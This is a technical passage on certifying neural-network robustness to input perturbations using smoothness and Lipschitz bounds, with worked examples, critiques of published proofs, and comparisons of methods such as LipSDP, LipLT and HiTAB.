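Rescaling the scores multiplies β by the same factor, just as it does L. A network with β = 50 may therefore be no more curved, relative to its slope, than one with β = 5. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, point out that robust models tend to have small gradients, and hence small Hessians, whether or not they are closer to linear. They propose to measure normalized curvature instead:

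C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + a small constant)

The small constant prevents division by zero. If the Hessian norm is 20 and the gradient norm is 2, then C is about 10. Dividing the scores by 10 reduces these norms to 2 and 0.2, but C stays about 10. If the curvature stayed the same, the gradient could change by as much as its own length over a distance of 1/C, which is about 0.1 here.

Srinivas and colleagues apply this measure to the loss, not to the margins. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change their ratio, but multiplying the logits by a constant can, because the loss is not a linear function of the logits. The normalized curvature of the margin doesn't change when the logits are multiplied by a constant.

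They also state that the error of the linear forecast, divided by the gradient norm at x, is at most half the largest normalized curvature times the step length. As printed, this is not correct. Taylor's theorem gives the square of the step length, and it uses the Hessian at a point along the step, where the gradient may be larger than at x. The function eˣ shows that squaring the length is not enough. Its normalized curvature is 1 everywhere, leaving aside the small constant. For a step of 2 from x = 0, the linear forecast is 3 and the true value is 7.39, an error of 4.39. The printed inequality allows 1, and the version with the square allows 2. If C is at most c along a step of length d, a valid limit on the error divided by g is

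(e^(cd) − 1 − cd) / c

For short steps the correction is small. At cd = 0.1, this limit exceeds cd²/2 by only about 3%.

### Inputs, weights and the beta in softplus

Papers on training often assume that the loss is β-smooth, usually in the network's weights. This assumption helps prove that gradient descent converges, or that a trained network will perform about as well on new data as on its training data. A robustness certificate covers changes to the input with the weights fixed, so it needs smoothness in the input.

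Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, separate the possibilities by naming four constants. They limit how fast the loss's gradient in the weights, and its gradient in the input, can change as either the weights or the input move. The following toy score, with one weight w, shows how different the constants can be:

f(w, x) = w sin(1000x)/1000

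At w = 1, the gradient with respect to the weight is sin(1000x)/1000, which doesn't change with the weight and changes with the input at a rate of at most 1. The gradient with respect to the input is cos(1000x), which changes with the input at a rate of up to 1,000. Only the bound of 1,000 limits how sharply the score can curve as an attacker moves the input.

In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use β for the mixed constant, which describes how the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input. They call their assumptions "widely adopted and validated in prior work". The toy score satisfies their two smoothness conditions with constants 0 and 1, even though it curves sharply in the input.

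Beta-smoothness needs to be justified even with respect to the weights. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) justifies it for networks with smooth activations, a softmax output and bounded weights. For ReLU networks, *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) shows that no single smoothness constant can hold throughout training, even if the network is shallow and the loss is smooth. The gradient jumps only on a set of weights with zero volume, but training typically crosses that set.

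One repair is to allow for the jumps. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) adds a constant to the permitted change in the gradient. Its condition has the same form as "η-approximate β-smoothness", which Zhang and colleagues adopt from earlier work:

change in gradient ≤ β × distance + η

The function |x| satisfies this condition with β = 0 and η = 2. Applied to inputs, the condition would allow a forecast error of up to η‖δ‖ + (β/2)‖δ‖². The jump term, η‖δ‖, grows in proportion to the distance, so it would weaken a certificate just as a steeper gradient at x would.

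Smoothness of the loss in the input also differs from smoothness of the scores. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* proves that its Hessian with respect to the logits has norm at most 1/2. By the chain rule, if the score vector has Lipschitz constant L_F and each score is β-smooth, the loss is smooth in the input with constant at most L_F²/2 + 2β. However, a smooth loss does not imply smooth scores. If the correct class has probability p, the scores' curvature enters the loss with a factor of at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.002 at p = 0.999, so the loss can be almost flat at a confident prediction even when the margin curves sharply.

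The softplus activation log(1 + exp(tz))/t has a sharpness parameter t that many papers and software libraries call beta. The function's slope stays below 1, and its second derivative is at most t/4. Setting this "beta" to 10 therefore gives each activation a smoothness constant of 2.5. The smoothness constant of the whole network also depends on its weights.

### How recent papers state the assumption

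Some papers choose a network that satisfies the assumption. Sinha and colleagues replace ReLU with ELU or sigmoid activations so that their theorems apply. They add that computing Hessians at the training points gives an approximate check of the required curvature. This check does not cover the space between those points. Singla and Feizi also say their curvature bound does not hold for ReLU networks.

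Other papers give weaker grounds for assuming smoothness. *Adversarial LassoNet* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains networks that select a small set of input features. It assumes that the loss has a Lipschitz gradient within the perturbation ball, and calls this "well-justified" because ReLU, GELU and sigmoid activations are Lipschitz and networks compose them in layers. But composing Lipschitz functions guarantees only a Lipschitz function, which may not have a Lipschitz gradient. For example, two ReLU units can compute |x|, which has no finite β on any interval around zero. The assumption is reasonable for GELU and sigmoid, whose second derivatives are bounded, but the paper's argument does not establish it for ReLU.

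The next step in their proof correctly shows that, given the assumption with constant β, the linear approximation of the loss is off by at most βρ²/2 within radius ρ. For a ReLU network followed by a smooth loss, such a bound holds if the ball is small enough to contain no kinks, but they don't check this at the radii they use. They report that their method lowers the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 14.08 to 10.13, but that Hessian is with respect to the weights, so it gives no value for β.

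An explicit error appears in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, where Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) train classifiers to ignore parts of the input that annotators have marked as irrelevant. They assume that the gradient with respect to those parts has norm at most D throughout a ball of radius ε. From this they infer that the Hessian norm is "trivially" at most D as well, and conclude that the output changes by at most

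Dε(1 + ε/2)

A bound on the gradient does not imply a bound on the Hessian. For example, the derivative of sin(kx)/k is never larger than 1 in absolute value, but its second derivative reaches k, which can be arbitrarily large. A bound on the Hessian does imply a Lipschitz gradient, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes for the cross-entropy loss. The proof by Ghitu and colleagues also needs the Hessian to exist everywhere along the step, but most of the networks they list use ReLU, so it does not.

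Their final inequality is still true. Integrating the gradient along the step limits the change to Dε, which is smaller than their bound, and this argument doesn't need the Hessian. The error does affect how they interpret the result, because they criticize a competing method for overlooking the extra term Dε²/2, which they call non-negligible in practice. A correct proof doesn't need that term, so it can't explain why their method would do better. Their experiments are separate evidence on whether it does.

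A more basic mismatch arises in spiking neural networks, whose units output 1 if an internal value crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a network is continuously differentiable and expands its output using a Hessian. Continuous differentiability doesn't guarantee that a Hessian exists, and a step function isn't even continuous. The "surrogate gradients" used in training are smooth stand-ins, not derivatives of the network's actual output. The expansion therefore doesn't bound how much a perturbation can change that output, although the paper's argument that units near their threshold are easily flipped doesn't depend on the expansion.

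An unmeasured constant matters less if the main result doesn't rely on it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes an attack that changes a few pixels to any value. Its analysis assumes that the margin's gradient with respect to one pixel's colour values has a Lipschitz constant λ. For three colour channels, the error in the gradient-based forecast of how changing that pixel affects the margin is then at most 1.5λ. The paper doesn't estimate λ, but it compares the forecasts with the true changes. After up to 1,000 steps of a test search, their correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. The attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try, and accepts a change only if the actual loss improves.

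One can also prove a limit on the gradient's change for a class of networks instead of assuming it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the input gradient of a convolutional network with random weights changes little within a ball. This guarantee does not automatically extend to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random.

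## How a smoothness bound gives a certified radius

A smoothness certificate uses the margin m at the input, the length g of the margin's gradient there, and a bound β on how fast that gradient can change. Here β refers to the margin, not to a single score. The running example has m = 2 and g = 1. For comparison, a Lipschitz certificate with constant L = 4 gives a radius of m/L = 2/4 = 0.5.

### From a quadratic bound to a radius

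The linear forecast of the margin after a step δ is m plus the inner product of the gradient with δ. For a step of length ε, that inner product can't be lower than −gε, which it reaches when the step points directly against the gradient. The forecast is off by at most βε²/2, as shown earlier. Subtracting both amounts from m gives a lower limit on the margin:

m(x + δ) ≥ m − gε − (β/2) ε², for every δ of length ε

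The right-hand side falls steadily as ε grows, and the prediction is safe until it reaches zero. Solving the quadratic equation gives ε = (√(g² + 2βm) − g)/β. Multiplying top and bottom by √(g² + 2βm) + g turns this into

radius = 2m / (g + √(g² + 2βm))

With several classes, Entesari and colleagues compute one radius per competing class and keep the smallest. They prove the certificate in the form with β in the denominator, which is equal to the form displayed here. The form here also works for β = 0 and avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers when β is small.

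With β = 2, the radius in the example is 4/(1 + √9) = 1.0, twice the Lipschitz radius. At that distance, the gradient and curvature terms each subtract 1 from the margin. With β = 12 the radius is 4/(1 + √49) = 0.5, and with β = 200 it is about 0.14.

As β goes to 0, the radius approaches m/g, the exact distance to the boundary for a linear margin. If g = 0, the radius is √(2m/β), because the margin has no slope at the input and only curvature can reduce it. In general, the radius is at most the smaller of these two values and at least (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, of it, with the lowest fraction occurring when the two are equal. Lowering β therefore helps little once √(2m/β) is well above m/g. In the example, m/g is 2, so no value of β certifies a radius above 2.

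No larger radius can be certified from m, g and β alone. For example, the one-input margin 2 − x − x² has m = 2, g = 1 and β = 2 at x = 0, and it reaches zero at x = 1, exactly the certified radius. A real network is usually robust beyond its certified radius, because its margin would match the bound only if it curved downwards at the full rate β all the way along the direction of steepest descent.

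A smoothness certificate takes a little more computation than a Lipschitz certificate. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one forward pass per certificate. The smoothness certificate also needs the gradient of each margin, which takes a backward pass for every competing class.

### When β holds only near the input

If β holds only inside a ball of radius R around the input, the certified radius can be at most R, as with a local Lipschitz constant. Suppose β is 4 within 0.7 of the input and 12 over the whole space. The formula gives 0.78 for β = 4, which the cap reduces to 0.7. The global value, β = 12, gives a certified radius of 0.5.

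Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a version that has the cap built in:

radius = max over R of min( R, m / (g + Rβ(R)/2) )

Here β(R) is the largest Hessian norm in the ball of radius R. For a fixed R, this bound is weaker than the quadratic formula because it computes the curvature term as if the step had length R. With β = 2 everywhere and R = 2, it certifies 0.67 instead of 1.0. The two agree at the best R. For training, Mustafa and colleagues assume that the margin is nearly quadratic near x, so they use the Hessian norm at x instead of the largest norm in the ball. The resulting penalty takes little compute, but it does not certify a radius.

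A curvature bound that holds only within 0.5 of x can't certify a radius above 0.5, but this cap is easy to overlook. For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi start from the radius that global curvature bounds certify, bound the curvature again inside that ball, recompute the radius, and repeat this five times. They say that the lower curvature "will surely increase" the certificate, but the cap still applies. In the running example, where the global β is 12, suppose the margin is linear up to distance 0.5 and then curves downwards at the full rate that β allows. The local β within 0.5 is 0, so the formula gives a radius of 2, but the boundary is at 0.92.

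Singla and Feizi also restrict their search to the ball, so the point it finds can't be farther away than the ball's radius. They report that the average certificate for one sigmoid network rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but the procedure as they describe it doesn't prove the larger figure. The fix is to accept from each pass only the smaller of the new radius and the radius of the ball it used. The first pass then doesn't improve the certificate, but a second pass on a larger ball can.

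### When smoothness beats a Lipschitz bound

Smoothness gives the tighter limit as long as gε + βε²/2 is at most Lε, which leads to the crossover given earlier:

ε ≤ 2(L − g)/β

For a certificate, the step length that matters is the Lipschitz radius m/L. If smoothness is still the tighter of the two there, it certifies at least as much. Substituting m/L for ε and rearranging gives a condition on β:

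β ≤ 2L(L − g)/m

In the example the limit is 2 × 4 × 3/2 = 12, which is why β = 12 gave a radius of exactly 0.5. Entesari and colleagues prove an equivalent condition, which has to hold for every competing class. The steep-step tanh margin from earlier meets this condition because its β of about 7,700 is below the limit of 20,000. For that margin, smoothness certifies a radius of about 0.016 and the global Lipschitz constant certifies 0.01, both far below the true distance of 0.1.

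The condition is easier to meet on small balls because the curvature term scales with the square of the distance, while the term from the gap between L and g scales linearly. Small margins therefore also favour the smoothness bound. With β = 12 and a margin of 0.2, smoothness certifies a radius of 0.117 and the Lipschitz bound certifies 0.05. With a margin of 20, they certify 1.74 and 5. As an input approaches the decision boundary, the ratio of the smoothness radius to the Lipschitz radius approaches L/g.

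In practice one can compute both radii and keep the larger. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, do the equivalent for bounds on a network's output. If both constants hold on the same region, combining them gives more than either alone. At distance s from x the slope is at most g + βs and also at most L, so the margin can fall only at the smaller of these rates. If the slope limit reaches L before the margin runs out, the radius is

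m/L + (L − g)² / (2βL)

Otherwise the smoothness radius applies unchanged. For the running example:

| β | Smoothness only | Lipschitz only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The crossover also depends on the norm. If an ℓ∞ perturbation moves each of n coordinates by ε, its squared Euclidean length is nε². Sharifi and Fazlyab show that, for a β measured in the Euclidean norm, the crossover becomes 2(L − g)/(nβ), with L and g now measured for ℓ∞ steps. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the curvature term is 784 times as large as for a Euclidean step of length ε, and the larger values of L and g in this norm only partly offset the increase.

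Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows how quickly the quadratic bound loosens in an experiment on trained networks. The experiment applies the bound to the cross-entropy loss as a function of the features that enter a network's last layer. In that setting, β has a simple sound value, D²/4, where D is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors. The radius formula is the one above, with the permitted increase in loss replacing the margin. This radius covers changes to the features, so a certificate for the image also needs a Lipschitz bound on the layers that compute those features.

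Opazo tested the bound on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and moving each feature vector in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The median ratio of the bound to the actual increase in loss was 1.04 for a step of 0.001% of the vector's length, 4.9 for 0.1%, and 38 for 1%. The constant D²/4 must hold even where the softmax loss curves most sharply, and most images are probably far from that point.

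The same paper shows that leaving out the gradient term can make the certified radius too large. Walter and colleagues had published a certificate based on curvature alone, arguing that training had reached a minimum of the loss. But at such a minimum only the average gradient over the training set has to be zero, and the gradients for individual examples can be nonzero and cancel. In Opazo's three-example counterexample, a change of 0.01 to the input raises the loss by more than 210 times what the published expression allows. On the ResNets, with a permitted increase of 0.10, the curvature-only radius was too large for 24% of model-image pairs. In the running example with β = 2, dropping g would give a radius of 1.41, although the boundary may be at 1.0.

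### Singla and Feizi's dual certificate

The closed formula uses the margin and gradient only at x. Singla and Feizi get more from the same curvature bounds by also evaluating the network at other points. Their starting point is the exact problem, which is to find the point z on the boundary, where m(z) = 0, that minimizes ½‖z − x‖². This is hard because the boundary can have almost any shape. They replace it with a problem that has no constraint:

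d(η) = min over all z of ½‖z − x‖² + η m(z)

The multiplier η sets the weight of the penalty on a positive margin. The second term is zero at the nearest boundary point, so d(η) can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. This is true for every η, so √(2d(η)) is a certified radius whenever d(η) is positive. The dual problem is to find the η that maximizes d(η), which gives the best certificate.

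Computing d(η) still requires a minimum over the whole input space, and this is where curvature comes in. Suppose every eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian lies between a and b, with a negative and b positive. The Hessian of the expression to be minimized is the identity matrix plus η times the margin's Hessian. None of its eigenvalues is negative as long as

−1/b ≤ η ≤ −1/a

The expression is convex in this range, so simple gradient steps lead to its global minimum. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of η by bisection, raising η if the margin at the solution is still positive and lowering it otherwise. Each value takes up to 20 steps.

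If the minimizing point z has a margin of exactly zero, it lies on the boundary, at a distance of √(2d(η)). No boundary point can be closer, so z is the nearest one and the certificate is the exact distance.

Two margin functions of one variable show the check succeeding and failing. For 2 − x − x² at x = 0, a is −2, so η can go up to 1/2. At η = 1/3 the minimizing point is z = 1, where the margin is zero, so the check succeeds and the radius of 1 is exact. For the straight line 2 − x, the true distance is 2, but suppose we can again prove only a = −2 for the curvature. Even at the largest permitted value, η = 1/2, the minimizing point is z = 0.5, where the margin is 1.5, so the check fails. The dual value of 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875 still certifies a radius of √1.75 ≈ 1.32, compared with 1.0 from the closed formula with β = 2.

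The dual radius is never smaller than the closed-form radius for the same bound on downward curvature. Replacing the margin in d(η) with its quadratic lower bound and choosing the best η gives exactly the closed-form radius, and the real margin can only raise d(η). However, Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to z rather than √(2d(η)). In the straight-line example, that distance is 0.5. The distance is a valid radius, but it omits the η m(z) term and can be smaller than the closed-form radius when the check fails.

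One can also say when the check will succeed. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, and η then equals the path's length divided by the gradient norm at its end. Since η can't exceed 1/|a|, the method finds the exact point only if

distance to boundary ≤ (gradient norm at the boundary) / |a|

Exact answers are therefore most likely for inputs close to the boundary and for networks with little downward curvature. Singla and Feizi's results on MNIST fit this. They trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer, with and without a penalty on the curvature bound:

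| Layers | Exact nearest point, no penalty | Exact nearest point, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% | 98.77% | 98.30% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% | 98.52% | 97.60% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% | 98.22% | 95.24% |

The same method solves a companion problem, finding the lowest margin anywhere in a ball of fixed radius. With the curvature penalty and a radius of 0.5, it found the provably worst perturbation for every input at all three depths. This settles whether each of those inputs is robust at 0.5, because a positive lowest margin proves robustness and a negative one comes with a counterexample. Without the penalty, the method found the provably worst perturbation for 5% of inputs with two layers and for none with three or four.

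These answers concern one margin per image because, unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi test only the class with the second-highest score. Another class may have a nearer boundary, so a full certificate would have to repeat the computation for each competing class, at up to 600 gradient evaluations per class. The closed form of Entesari and colleagues needs only one gradient per class, works in any ℓp norm, and applies to activations such as ELU that lack a second derivative at some points. One can also differentiate it to reward large radii directly during training, although Entesari and colleagues found a penalty on the global curvature bound more efficient.

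### Proving that an attack exists

Smoothness also limits how far the margin can lie above its linear forecast, which gives Entesari and colleagues the attack certificate described earlier. It applies if g² is at least 2βm, and its distance can also be written as

2m / (g + √(g² − 2βm))

This formula differs from the one for the certified radius only in the sign under the square root. A decision boundary must lie within the distance it gives, in the direction given by the gradient.

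The condition is strict. In the running example it requires β ≤ 0.25, and all the values used so far are larger. With β = 0.2, the true distance lies between the certified radius of 1.71 and the attack distance of 2.76. Both bounds approach m/g = 2 as β approaches zero.

Entesari and colleagues tried this on a six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly. At a radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, certified accuracy was 47.16%. They obtained attack certificates for 808 images, 645 of them within that radius, and conclude that robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74%. But they also ran an ordinary gradient attack, which gave a tighter upper limit of 48.46%. The attack certificates therefore didn't narrow the range further, though they made it unnecessary to attack 645 of the images.

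Attack certificates work less often on networks whose layers limit the Lipschitz constant to 1. On one such CIFAR-10 model, about 150 of roughly 5,000 correctly classified images (3%) received one. All of the certified images were within 0.07 of a decision boundary.

### Bounding the change in the Hessian

A global β must cover the sharpest curvature anywhere, even if the margin is nearly linear around x. Entesari and Fazlyab's method, described earlier, avoids this by using the Hessian at x and the Hessian's Lipschitz constant. They published it in May 2026 as HiTAB (Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds).

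Let γ be a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian. After a step of length s, the curvature in any direction differs from its value at x by at most γs. Integrating once shows that the slope is off by at most γs²/2, and integrating again that the margin is off by at most γs³/6. Let h be the strongest downward curvature at x, or zero if the margin doesn't curve downwards there. Then

m(x + δ) ≥ m − gε − (h/2) ε² − (γ/6) ε³

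The certified radius is the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero. Suppose the running example has a global β of 12, but h is only 2 and γ is 6. The equation becomes ε + ε² + ε³ = 2, which gives a radius of 0.81 instead of 0.5. The cubic bound is at least as tight as the quadratic one when

ε ≤ 3(β − h)/γ

Like the crossover with the Lipschitz bound, this favours small balls. HiTAB computes the Lipschitz, quadratic and cubic bounds and uses whichever is tightest.

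Entesari and Fazlyab tested HiTAB on a controller rather than a classifier. The controller was a neural network that had learned to steer a simulated quadrotor drone around two spherical obstacles by imitating a conventional controller. The network has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units and three outputs. The drone's state consists of six numbers for position and velocity, and the task was to enclose all the states it could reach within one second, in ten time steps. The mathematical problem is the same as in certification, since both tasks require a proven limit on a network's output over a region of inputs.

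To reach a chosen precision, they used a procedure called branch and bound. It bounds the output over a box of inputs, splits the box if the bound is too loose, and repeats this on the pieces. A tighter bound means fewer pieces, or branches. The comparison was with Sharifi and Fazlyab's method, which uses the gradient and a local bound on the Hessian norm. The figures are averages over ten runs:

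| Tolerance | Method | Branches | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and Hessian bound | 908,000 | 320 s |
| 0.01 | HiTAB | 119,700 | 109 s |
| 0.001 | Gradient and Hessian bound | 1,613,000 | 555 s |
| 0.001 | HiTAB | 434,800 | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, HiTAB cut the number of branches by a factor of 7.6 and the run time by a factor of 2.9. At the tighter tolerance, it cut the number of branches by a factor of 3.7, but run time fell by only 4%, which is less than the variation between runs. Each branch took roughly three times as long, probably because HiTAB computes a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for each one.

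An earlier experiment by Sharifi and Fazlyab shows the benefit of adding the gradient and a Hessian bound to a method that uses only Lipschitz constants. On a quadrotor controller of the same size, with a tolerance of 0.01, the Lipschitz-only method needed 4.89 million branches and 679 seconds. Their method, which uses the gradient and a Hessian bound, needed 0.93 million branches and 386 seconds, even though the Lipschitz-only method used tighter constants. With those tighter constants, their method needed 0.46 million branches and 181 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, it took 454 seconds, compared with 531 for HiTAB. This comparison is rough because the timings come from separate experiments, but tighter constants may help as much as a higher-order bound.

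The quadrotor network is too small to show whether HiTAB would help with image classifiers. It has six inputs, so halving the input box along every dimension gives 64 pieces, whereas a 784-pixel digit would give 2⁷⁸⁴. Its Hessian has 36 entries, compared with about 23 billion for the ImageNet pictures described earlier. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix, but they used the full Hessian in their experiments because it was faster at this size.

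The bound on γ builds up layer by layer, and a network with two hidden layers is too shallow to show how quickly it grows with depth. Even Sharifi and Fazlyab's simpler method went from 0.05 seconds on small random tanh networks with one hidden layer to 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three. The HiTAB experiments also cover only box-shaped regions, so they don't show how much the cubic bound would add to a Euclidean certificate, which doesn't need any splitting.

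## Proving upper bounds on the two constants

A sound bound on L or β has to hold at infinitely many inputs, but a network has only finitely many weights. The usual methods therefore work from the weights and from known limits on the slope and curvature of each activation function. A network with two tanh units is small enough to solve by hand, so it can serve as a test of how close these methods get:

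f(x) = tanh(3x₁) + tanh(x₂)

The hidden-layer weight matrix W has 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and the output weights are (1, 1). Since tanh is steepest at zero, the gradient of f has its largest norm at the origin, where it equals (3, 1). The true Lipschitz constant is that norm, √10 ≈ 3.16.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

A layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. An activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 doesn't stretch it further. For a network of K such layers, this gives

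L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

In the example, W has norm 3 and the output weights have length √2, so the product is 4.24, about a third too high. It is too high because no change in the input gets the full stretch from both layers. The hidden layer stretches changes along x₁ the most, but these move only one unit, and the output responds most strongly when both units move together.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain that the product is loose unless the activation layer carries the direction that one layer stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most. They calculate that if these directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest, every activation layer in a wide network makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five linear layers and four activation layers between them,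 the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴ ≈ 97. Trained layers are not independent of each other and usually stretch several directions strongly, so the factor can be smaller.

The product is easy to compute because it needs only one spectral norm per layer. Power iteration, the usual algorithm for this, approaches the norm from below, so a run stopped before it converges doesn't give a sound upper bound. Convolution layers can also be very large when written as matrices. A first layer with 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels has only 9,408 weights, but its matrix for an ImageNet picture has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

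In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) bound a layer's norm without using the large matrix. They rearrange the filter weights into four small matrices, take the smallest of the four spectral norms, and multiply it by the square root of the filter's area, which is 7 for a 7-by-7 filter. They prove that this is never below the layer's true norm. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bound was 1.8 times the true norm for the first layer and at most about 1.55 times for the other 16 layers in their comparison. Each bound took about 0.03 seconds or less to compute, while exact methods took up to 1 or 16 seconds per layer, depending on the algorithm.

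These small excesses also multiply, to a factor of about 60 across the 17 layers. Even the exact norms have a product of about 2 × 10¹⁴, which is the bound the product rule would give for a plain chain of layers with the same norms. It isn't a bound for ResNet-18 itself, which also has skip connections and normalization layers.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard, even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. If such a network has one output, its gradient depends on which units are on, and the squared length of the gradient is a convex quadratic function of the units' slopes, each between 0 and 1. Finding L can therefore require maximizing a convex quadratic over a hypercube, which is NP-hard. Luo and colleagues cite a stronger result by Jordan and Dimakis, that even approximating L is intractable in general. Their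 proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT cannot be solved in subexponential time.

Scaman and Virmaux improve on the product with SeqLip, which splits the problem into pairs of neighbouring layers and searches for the worst slopes between the two layers in each pair. For the tanh example it gives the true value, 3.16. They can try every on-off pattern if the inner layers have at most about 20 units. For larger layers they use a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check. The greedy search may miss the worst pattern, so its result is not a proven upper bound.

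### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduces LipSDP, which computes a sound upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without searching over activation patterns. The method relies on known limits on an activation function's slope between any two points.

In the example, let u be the difference between two inputs, and let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting changes in the two hidden units' outputs. Because tanh has slopes between 0 and 1, a₁ lies between 0 and 3u₁, and a₂ lies between 0 and u₂. It follows that

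a₁(3u₁ − a₁) ≥ 0 and a₂(u₂ − a₂) ≥ 0

The output changes by a₁ + a₂. To prove that L² is at most ρ, we need to show that ρ‖u‖² − (a₁ + a₂)² is never negative. For ρ = 10, this expression equals

(20/9) a₁(3u₁ − a₁) + 20 a₂(u₂ − a₂) + 10(u₁ − a₁/3)² + 10(u₂ − a₂)² + (a₁/3 − 3a₂)²

Every term is non-negative, so L is at most √10, which is its exact value. LipSDP has to find the multipliers 20/9 and 20. For a larger network, a solver looks for one multiplier per hidden unit and the smallest ρ that makes such a proof possible. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

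Solving the program in polynomial time can still take long, because its matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. An ImageNet picture alone would contribute 150,528 rows. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, however, so most of the matrix is empty. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use this structure to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The bound stays the same, and the saving in computation grows with depth. Other researchers have rewritten the program for faster, first-order solvers, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally still far less scalable than the product of norms.

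### LipLT

LipLT, which *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* introduced, lies between the product and LipSDP in both accuracy and cost. It rests on a rearrangement called a loop transformation. If an activation function φ has slopes between 0 and 1, we can split it into a straight line and a remainder:

φ(z) = z/2 + ψ(z)

The remainder ψ has slopes between −1/2 and 1/2, so it at least halves any change. The straight-line parts of neighbouring layers combine into an ordinary matrix product, whose norm takes account of how the layers line up. For one hidden layer with weights W and output weights v, the bound becomes

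L ≤ ½ ‖vW‖ + ½ ‖v‖ ‖W‖

In the example, the bound is 1.58 + 2.12 = 3.70. The bound is never larger than the product, because ‖vW‖ cannot exceed ‖v‖ ‖W‖. It is smaller by at most a factor of two per activation layer, because the remainders still contribute half of the old product at each step.

For deeper networks, the method expands the network into one fully linear path and other paths that pass through the remainders. The number of spectral norms to compute grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can compute many of them in parallel. The paper tested LipLT on image classifiers with up to eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. For the bound that multiplies the whole network's constant by √2, using LipLT instead of the product lowered the average from 2,760 to 420 on MNIST, from 140 to 23 on CIFAR-10, and from 2,057 to 60 on Tiny-ImageNet. However, the networks were trained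 with a penalty on large LipLT bounds, which biases the comparison towards LipLT. Bounding each pair of classes directly lowered the MNIST average further, from 420 to 64.

None of these global methods uses the biases, the constants that a layer adds before its activation function. A network with one input shows what this costs:

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(3x − b)

If b = 0, the two units cancel and f is zero everywhere. If b = 6, f rises with slope 3 between x = 0 and x = 2 and is flat elsewhere. The weights are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the weights must return a bound of at least 3 for both.

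| Method | tanh(3x₁) + tanh(x₂) | ReLU(3x) − ReLU(3x − b) | Work for K layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 4.24 | 6 | K spectral norms |
| LipLT | 3.70 | 3 | About K²/2 spectral norms |
| LipSDP | 3.16 | 3 | A semidefinite program over all units |
| True constant | 3.16 | 0 if b = 0; 3 if b = 6 | NP-hard in general |

### Local bounds on L

Local methods do use the biases. They start with bound propagation, which passes the limits of the perturbation ball through the network to compute lower and upper bounds on each unit's input. With b = 6 and a ball of radius 1 around x = 5, both ReLU units receive positive inputs everywhere in the ball. Their slopes are fixed at 1, so their contributions to the slope of f cancel and the local constant is 0. Around x = 2 with radius 0.5, the unit with the bias may be on or off, and the slope of f can be anything from 0 to 3.

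Luo and colleagues describe how Weng and colleagues turned this into a bound called Fast-Lip. For each input coordinate, the method adds the contributions of the units that are certainly on to the worst-case combination of the units that could be either on or off. This limits how large each gradient entry can be, and combining these limits gives a bound on the gradient norm. The bound depends on the ball, so it must be recomputed for every image, whereas a global constant applies to all images. As the ball grows, more units become uncertain and the advantage over a global constant shrinks.

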